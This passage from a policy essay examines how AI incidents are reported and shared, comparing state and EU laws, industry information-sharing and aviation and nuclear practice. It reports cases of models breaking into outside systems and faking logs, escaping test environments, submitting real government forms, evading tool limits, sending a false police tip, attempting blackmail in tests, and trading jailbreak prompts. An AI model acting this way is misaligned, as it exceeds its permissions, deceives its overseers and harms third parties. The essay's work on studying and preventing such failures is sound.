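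The chain-of-thought bug does not fit either, because nobody suffered an identifiable harm and no outsider stepped in at the last moment. An editor could at most file it as an issue, the database's term for a possible harm that has not yet occurred or has not been detected. Researchers give issues less attention. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025), for example, removed them before testing software that matches reports to incidents.

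None of the 148 incidents added from May through July 2026 concerns the bug, although Anthropic disclosed it in April and OpenAI in May. Judging by their titles, only two of the 148 arose in a developer's tests of its own models. One was the Hugging Face breach. In the other, Claude Mythos Preview posted on public websites details of how to escape its test environment. Both had effects outside the tests. The Mythos entry is dated April 7 but has a higher number than the Hugging Face entry, so editors probably added it at least fifteen weeks after that date, when break-ins had already become news.

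There is a case for the harm rule. It keeps editors from having to judge thousands of hypothetical dangers, and the OECD's monitor shows what can happen without it. But it means that the database is weakest on failures that developers catch early, which are the cheapest ones to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, unlike older high-risk industries. (Laws that compel companies to report incidents, and the records that security researchers keep of software flaws, have different rules.)

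### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation built such a system after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

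The FAA first invited pilots to report mistakes directly to it, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It still runs the program, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not normally fine the pilot or suspend their license. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation.

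At NASA, analysts with long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read the reports. They can telephone the reporter to ask for missing details. They then remove names and other identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. If the report describes a fixable hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it cannot order anyone to fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database.

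The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million since 1976. At that rate, it receives as many reports in about 13 hours as the AI Incident Database added incidents in three months. The comparison is loose, because reports are people's accounts and incidents are events, but it shows how much more a system can collect when people have a reason to report their own mistakes.

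Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a similar channel for AI that removes identities so that engineers can share details of failures without fear. This would address McGregor's worry about discovery, since a record without names is of little use to a plaintiff. But if submissions were fully anonymous, analysts couldn't call reporters back. NASA's analysts can, because the agency knows who its reporters are and keeps their identities confidential.

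Hiding the source would also be harder, because only a few companies train the most advanced models, whereas thousands of American pilots could have misread a given chart. Many readers would recognize Anthropic from a report that reasoning leaked to the scoring program in 8% of episodes, mostly in office work and computer use, and removing those details would make the report much less useful. The incentive to report would need to change too, because an AI engineer has no license to protect. She risks being fired or sued by her employer, and AI has no counterpart to NASA or the FAA that could waive those penalties.

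### Collecting reports and learning from them

Incident reporting systems modeled on aviation's can disappoint, as those in hospitals did. By the mid-2010s, England's national system was receiving well over a million reports a year. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organizations, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had copied aviation's collection of reports but put far less effort into investigating the most revealing cases and changing how people worked. They encouraged staff to report as much as possible and treated the number of reports as a measure of safety.

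Sidhu and colleagues likewise concluded that collecting reports of AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. They also found no agreement on what the reports are for. Some proposed forms require enough detail to work out a cause, while others only flag events for investigation. Flagging makes sense if someone is ready to investigate, but most entries in the AI Incident Database have no investigator. Macrae's criticism applies even more to the OECD's automated monitor, which can add thousands of entries without anyone asking why a single failure happened.

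Macrae's later work suggests that investigation can add information about sources of risk in a company's organization and culture as well as its technology. He identified 24 such sources in a 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Richards and colleagues point out that he could do so because public investigators had already published detailed reports on the crash.

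## Incident reports to governments

Governments can require an AI company to report a failure that no victim or journalist knows about. California has had such a law, SB 53, since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The value of these laws to other developers depends on whether authorities share the lessons from the reports they receive.

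### What companies must report

The three state laws share one definition of a reportable event, called a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm. These are death or injury after somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

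According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply with the Act. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

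| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
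| Published summary | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | None required |

A report that satisfies the state laws can be very short. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing the event, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither state requires the report to include the cause, a test or a fix.

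The European code calls for much more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis, the company's response, and any related pattern of near misses. A signatory has five days to file a first report on a cyberattack, then must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Engineers at other companies could learn a lot from that final report if they had access to it.

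### Two failures tested against the laws

Suppose a company accidentally lets its scoring program read a model's reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and the error harms nobody. No state category applies, because nobody was injured and the model deceived no one. The European definition also requires harm, and the code covers near misses only when they relate to a serious incident. California might still learn of the bug, because SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries to the state, by default every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But the company decides whether the bug is relevant to that risk, and the summaries are confidential.

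It is less clear whether the state definition covers a model that breaks into an outside system during a test. Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The models had arguably deceived their developer by getting around its restrictions and trying to steal answers, although outsiders did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach had injured nobody and caused little financial harm.

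California officials concluded that the law did not apply. At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, an outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI, but does little to show a higher risk of catastrophe. New York will probably reach the same conclusion because its law uses the same wording, although its new office can write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

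According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act required the report, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists, and the European Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. The code covers the breach more clearly. Of the three regimes, only the European one can reasonably be read as covering the breach, and none covers the training error.

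### What comes back to other developers

From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must combine the incidents, remove the companies' names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The state can also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but this list does not include other AI developers. They also cannot get the reports through California's public records law, because the reports are exempt from it.

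New York's office will publish its first yearly report in 2028, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The EU has no equivalent. Under its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send "qualified alerts" to the AI Office. The Act also lets the EU share confidential reports with foreign authorities that agree to protect them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy institute, found that the European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

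Yearly summaries are too slow and too general to prevent many repeat failures. A failure that a company reports to California in February 2027 would appear in a summary about eleven months later, in early 2028. By comparison, Irregular warned OpenAI about the fault in its hacking tests two days after hearing of it from Anthropic. An engineer who read in a summary that two models had deceived their developers would also have nothing to check.

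California's first summary may contain very little. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because officials read the threshold strictly, an empty summary would not show whether anyone had complied.

The American nuclear power industry has a compulsory reporting system that sends lessons back to plant operators. When a plant has a reportable event, its operator has 60 days to file a report that includes the cause, the corrective actions and any similar earlier events at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes these reports public. If an event could matter elsewhere, the commission sends other operators an information notice and expects them to check whether the problem applies to their plants. A similar one-page notice about the scoring bug could have described the leak and explained how to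 inspect what the scoring program receives.

### Federal demands in the autumn of 2026

No American federal law clearly requires AI companies to report incidents, but the White House began demanding reports in October 2026, after a disclosure by Anthropic. On October 8, the company told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications.

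The next day the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

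Anthropic considered these incidents much less severe than its earlier break-ins. It gave less detail than usual, partly because the affected organizations asked it not to name them. Even so, another developer could search its own transcripts for shortened links or for forms sent to real websites. It could also restrict some kinds of internet access during testing, as Anthropic did, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

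One of the incidents shows a limit of reporting deadlines. In July a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a similar deadline would have affected only the last week or so of a delay of more than two months, and better monitoring would have saved far more time.

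In response to Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation but, Aydogan noted, specified no penalties. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

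On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm, or even an effect on anyone outside the company. The breach of Hugging Face clearly meets it, and the visa applications appear to as well.

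The scoring bug is not a control incident, because no agent took an uninstructed action, but it might be a control near miss, which the agencies define as an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They say near misses can reveal weaknesses in the measures meant to detect control incidents. A company could reasonably decide that a bug that teaches models to hide their intentions qualifies, but it could as easily decide that the risk was too remote. Nobody could overrule that decision, because the practices are voluntary.

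Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, find root causes, write after-action reports, notify the government and share information publicly. If a company did all this, other developers would get much of what they need without waiting for an official summary. The government's part is less developed. According to Hoefer, companies can send reports of incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, still listed sharing incident information as future work.

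The federal practices could also affect state law. New York's office may approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If it approved a federal process that covered near misses, companies that chose to follow that process might have to report failures that New York's own definition leaves out.

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

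Much of the case for compulsory reporting is that, as GovAI notes, the public learned of none of this year's incidents through a reporting law, even though some of these laws were already in force. Arnold and Llerena add that a voluntary system puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than companies that don't offer information. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage.

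Companies also make poor choices when they decide for themselves when and how to report. Fischer and Presta found that after one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the law should require only a simple notice at first and the details later.

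The main objection is that a law can force a company to file a report but can't make the report useful. As Hoefer argues, a candid account can help a regulator or prosecutor as well as a plaintiff. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million both for failing to report an incident and for failing to follow the company's own published safety framework, so an honest root-cause analysis could be evidence that the company broke its framework. A lawyer who noticed this would probably cut the report down to the four required items.

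Events in California have probably strengthened that fear. On November 16 the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which the state's attorney general called "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Another part of the state's government had already decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Silence could not have protected OpenAI once Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, but a company whose incident is still secret may conclude that it should say as little as possible.

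Still, state reports would be thin even without fear of penalties, because the laws require so little. Europe is a better test of whether that fear matters, since reports under the code are supposed to explain causes, and the AI Office still found OpenAI's report inadequate. Lawyers may have cut details from it, but OpenAI may also have had few answers at the time, or believed that it had no obligation to the office.

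Several proposals try to make it safer for companies to report candidly. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they report. It also recommends having independent investigators examine serious incidents, so that the company's account is not the only one. The European Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. However, a federal agency's leniency would not normally bind California's attorney general.

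A government could also require reports of some failures and rely on voluntary reports for others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. American aviation already combines compulsory crash investigations with pilots' confidential reports to NASA. A break-in at a real company resembles a crash because outsiders have been harmed and need answers. The scoring bug is more like a pilot's misread chart, because only the people who made the mistake are likely to know about it. A legal duty to report it would be hard to enforce, so regulators would depend on the company's willingness to report it.

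## Private information sharing between AI companies

A company might describe a training error to a rival in confidence even if it would rather not describe it to a regulator. A private warning can go out within days and include details that lawyers would cut from a public account. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have had a formal arrangement for this since March 2025. They share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them founded in 2023.

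### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The agreement is voluntary, so each company decides what to share. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers worked on its scope and legal protections for about a year. More simply, the Forum also made sure that researchers in similar jobs at other companies heard about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI's published reports on people who misused its models. Public documents often don't reach such researchers, as with the leak that Anthropic reported deep inside a system card.

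The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table gives the nearest match among recent AI failures.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Nearest recent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Reasoning that leaked to scoring programs |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, signs of an intrusion | None |
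| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, model autonomy | Models that broke into real systems during tests |

A company that receives information may use it only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as testing models and improving safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that a narrow scope brings together the teams who work on a given risk and gives them information they can use. The limits on use should also help companies comply with competition law, because a warning that stays with safety staff is unlikely to affect prices or release dates. The Forum has described its arrangements for confidentiality, intellectual property and antitrust compliance only in general terms.

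In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. In May it added that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it did not describe them.

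Outsiders can't tell from this whether the six companies exchange warnings every week or only a few files a year, or whether one of them supplies most of the material. Some secrecy is sensible, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish the number of warnings and how many led a recipient to change something.

### Whether a training error qualifies

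A company's lawyer could argue either way about whether the first category covers the scoring bug. Under a literal reading it does, because leaked reasoning is a weakness that may compromise a model's safety. But the Forum's list of examples ends with "other attempts to bypass model safeguards", which suggests a narrower reading that would exclude accidental leaks.

Observed misalignment fits these categories less well. The third category mentions autonomy, but only as a capability. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated, the troubling part was how the model was inclined to behave. A company could share that its model can break into a network without sharing how readily the model ignores signs that the network is real.

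The limits on use allow recipients to apply what they learn to "safety-specific model development practices", which ought to cover repairs to scoring code. But a repair that stops a model from cheating on coding tasks may also make it better at coding, and the recipient's lawyers might hesitate to approve using a rival's confidential warning for that.

The Forum gave some support to the broader reading in its May 2026 brief, where it argued that voluntary exchange is generally better than compulsory reporting for handling near misses and early warning signs. Still, nothing public shows that a lesson about a training error has passed between members under the agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI had both belonged to it for over a year when they disclosed their scoring bugs, and neither has mentioned any private warning between them.

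### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The best-documented private exchange about alignment took place outside the agreement's published categories. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, and they published the results together that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the external filters that normally block harmful requests, so the other could see how the model itself behaved.

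Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in simulated situations where they could flatter a user, help with a crime, protect themselves from replacement or sabotage a task. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and all the models sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator.

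OpenAI tested whether Claude would obey a developer's instructions over a user's, resist jailbreaks and avoid making up facts. Claude was good at keeping its instructions secret, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. One successful jailbreak rephrased a harmful request as a question about the past. On some factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, so they made few errors, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

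The tests showed each company weaknesses in its own models. Anthropic saw OpenAI's models resist jailbreaks that worked on Claude, which suggests that better defenses were feasible. It also found that Claude Opus 4, like GPT-4.1, sometimes went along with a simulated user's delusions, a few months after OpenAI published its account of sycophancy in GPT-4o. OpenAI learned that two of its widely used models were weak at resisting misuse. It responded that GPT-5, released that August, was better on sycophancy, made-up facts and misuse. The tests probably had little to do with that improvement, because GPT-5 came out so soon after them.

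Both companies warned against exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. The tests could reveal problems in a model's behavior but not their causes, since neither company could inspect the other's training data or scoring code. They could not have uncovered a leak of reasoning to graders, for example. The companies also remained commercial rivals. At the start of August, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service. It said it would keep access open for safety testing.

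### Cooperation in the autumn of 2026

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes him comparing this to how airlines help each other on safety. His reported remarks include no example of one company telling another about a fault.

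Much of the known cooperation concerns a new standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In late September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed reports that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to establish it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

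An incident-reporting standard could help lessons spread if it required reports to give the cause of a fault and a test for it, and if the reports went to other developers. The published plans don't settle either point or specify how the body would enforce its rules. Membership is also unsettled. The Chinese journalist 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the organizers did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

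A wider promise followed on November 9, when six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the text sets no deadlines and that Google and Meta did not sign. A break-in would clearly count as a serious incident, but a scoring bug that has harmed nobody probably would not.

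### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry built its system for sharing lessons after a warning failed to reach the people who needed it. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened and stuck. Cooling water escaped, but the gauge that operators relied on showed the water level rising, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about twenty minutes, they realized what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor, which had been running at only 9% of full power, suffered no serious damage.

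Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at high power could well have uncovered the core. He proposed an instruction for operators at the company's other plants. A manager who dealt with those customers worried that the instruction might cause a different problem. He asked another department about it but got no answer.

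On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. Its operators also misread the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor was close to full power. The valve leaked for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

For thirteen months, Babcock & Wilcox had a written account of the symptom, the cause and a proposed fix. The warning didn't reach the operators because nobody was responsible for making sure it went out. Nobody was trying to hide it, and no law prevented the company from sharing it. An agreement like the Forum's allows companies to send warnings, but permission alone would not have helped Dunn.

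### How the nuclear institute makes plants learn

In 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and spread lessons. Its staff read event reports from every plant, pick out the events that could matter elsewhere and work out their causes. For the most important events, INPO sends every plant a report with recommendations that it must address.

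About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other companies' plants. They watch operators at work, question managers and check whether the plant has carried out earlier recommendations. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. A visitor who has run a similar reactor can notice things that an operator would never think to write down, and she takes what she sees back to her own plant.

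Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), explains why rival companies accept this. After Three Mile Island, managers believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant, so each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the industry. The companies also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because federal law requires the owners of all other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

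INPO also used pressure, because fear of a common disaster did not make every company cooperate. At a private annual meeting, its president showed the industry's chief executives each other's grades. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and took the grades into account when it set premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed this pressure with its power to shut plants. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and its top two executives soon left.

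INPO keeps its grades and plant reports private, which encourages plant staff to speak openly but makes it hard for outsiders to judge its work. It has missed serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The industry had known about damage from such leaks for years.

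### Which of these conditions hold in AI

Leading AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways. Their systems are similar, so a fault found at one company is worth checking for at others. Many early staff at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had served in the nuclear navy and shared its habits and vocabulary, and AI companies that hire from each other have a similar common background. AI developers also share a risk to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict rules for all of them.

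Enforcement is much weaker among AI companies than in the nuclear industry. No organization can grade an AI developer in front of its rivals' chief executives and then affect its insurance premiums, and no law makes OpenAI pay for harm caused by Google's model. Membership is also less complete. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations covers every American company that runs a nuclear power plant, but as of May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange left out Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all the Chinese laboratories. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing information with developers outside its membership.

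Competition is probably the biggest difference. When INPO began, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they did not gain customers when another company had an accident. An AI customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in minutes. INPO has survived even though many power companies have since had to compete in wholesale markets, so competition does not make such an arrangement impossible. But buyers in those markets rarely choose electricity based on a plant's safety record.

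An AI company has less reason to withhold a warning from a rival when customers can't easily tell whose model is safer. Failures such as blackmail are rare, so a business that hears of one in ChatGPT can't easily check whether Claude is any better, and it may decide to use less AI altogether. That gives Anthropic a reason to help OpenAI prevent such failures. But customers notice at once when one model refuses a reasonable request that another accepts, so a company that learns how to train a model to refuse less often has good reason to keep the method to itself.

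A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how these motives combine. Suppose a company finds a fault that a rival probably shares, and without a warning the fault has a 10% chance of causing a public accident at the rival. The accident would cost the first company 100 in lost trust and new rules but bring it 60 from customers who leave the rival, a net loss of 40. Preventing a 10% chance of that loss is worth 4, so a warning that costs 3 in staff and lawyers' time is worth sending. If the company expected to gain 80 from the rival's customers, the warning would be worth only 2, and the company would not send it.

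The same warning would be worth 10 to a company with no customers to gain. But if the chance of a public accident is only 1%, preventing it is worth 1 to that company, so a warning that costs 3 still isn't worth sending. Many alignment failures found in training are like this, because each one is unlikely to cause visible harm. INPO gets around the problem by paying permanent staff to find and send warnings, which leaves little work for the plant where the event happened.

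The result changes if the possible accident is bad enough. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, preventing a 1% chance of it is worth nearly 100, and gaining or losing customers hardly affects the decision. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned of catastrophes on that scale. If they believe those warnings, self-interest alone should lead them to share far more than a company that expects only bad publicity. Even so, each company would probably invest too little in finding faults, because much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

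### What competition law allows

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, but they usually judge exchanges of information by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. A script that checks whether reasoning reaches a scoring program contains no information about prices or release dates, so AI companies should face little antitrust risk in sharing one. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies took a similar view of companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. An agreement to delay new models until every company has fixed a fault would be far riskier, because it limits what customers can buy.

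Good intentions may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

The public argument in 2026 has mixed up sharing information with slowing AI development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay. He asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*), and wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Lehane replied three days later that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver.

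On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The lawsuit targets the alleged slowdown and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. But a company lawyer who has read the complaint may well want to approve every message to a rival, even a harmless one about scoring code.

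Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for companies that share information about loss of control over AI, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. The exemption would make sharing this information legally safer but would not permit a slowdown. "Loss of control" describes many alignment failures better than the Forum's categories do. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year.

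Federal officials have been hostile to the companies' broader requests. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 reported that the administration later called the bid for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

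AI companies may find it easier to get guidance on antitrust law than an exemption from it. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that coordinate the release of new AI capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. But many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A request limited to exchanging tests for faulty scoring code would have a much better chance of a favorable answer than a request to slow down together.

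## Red-team communities and outside evaluators

Rival developers can learn from the same failure without talking to each other if a third party examines both their models. Red-teamers, who attack or probe AI systems to find their faults, often try the same attack on every model they can access. Outside evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test or audit models built by others, often for several developers in the same year.

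### How an attack moves from one model to another

Most public red-teaming tests for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker types a direct injection into a conversation, and puts an indirect one in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

Moving an attack from one chatbot to another takes little effort. Someone who finds wording that works on one company's chatbot can paste it into a rival's with a different request and see within seconds whether it works. She needs no access to either company's code. Unlike Collins's laser builders, she has all the knowledge she needs in a few lines of text.

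Groups on Reddit, Discord and similar sites trade jailbreak prompts. Xinyue Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), collected 1,405 of them from such sites and from open datasets, covering about a year. Five of the prompts worked roughly 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have read it too, so the delay in blocking it must have come from the difficulty of spotting one effective prompt among many, or of repairing the weakness behind it.

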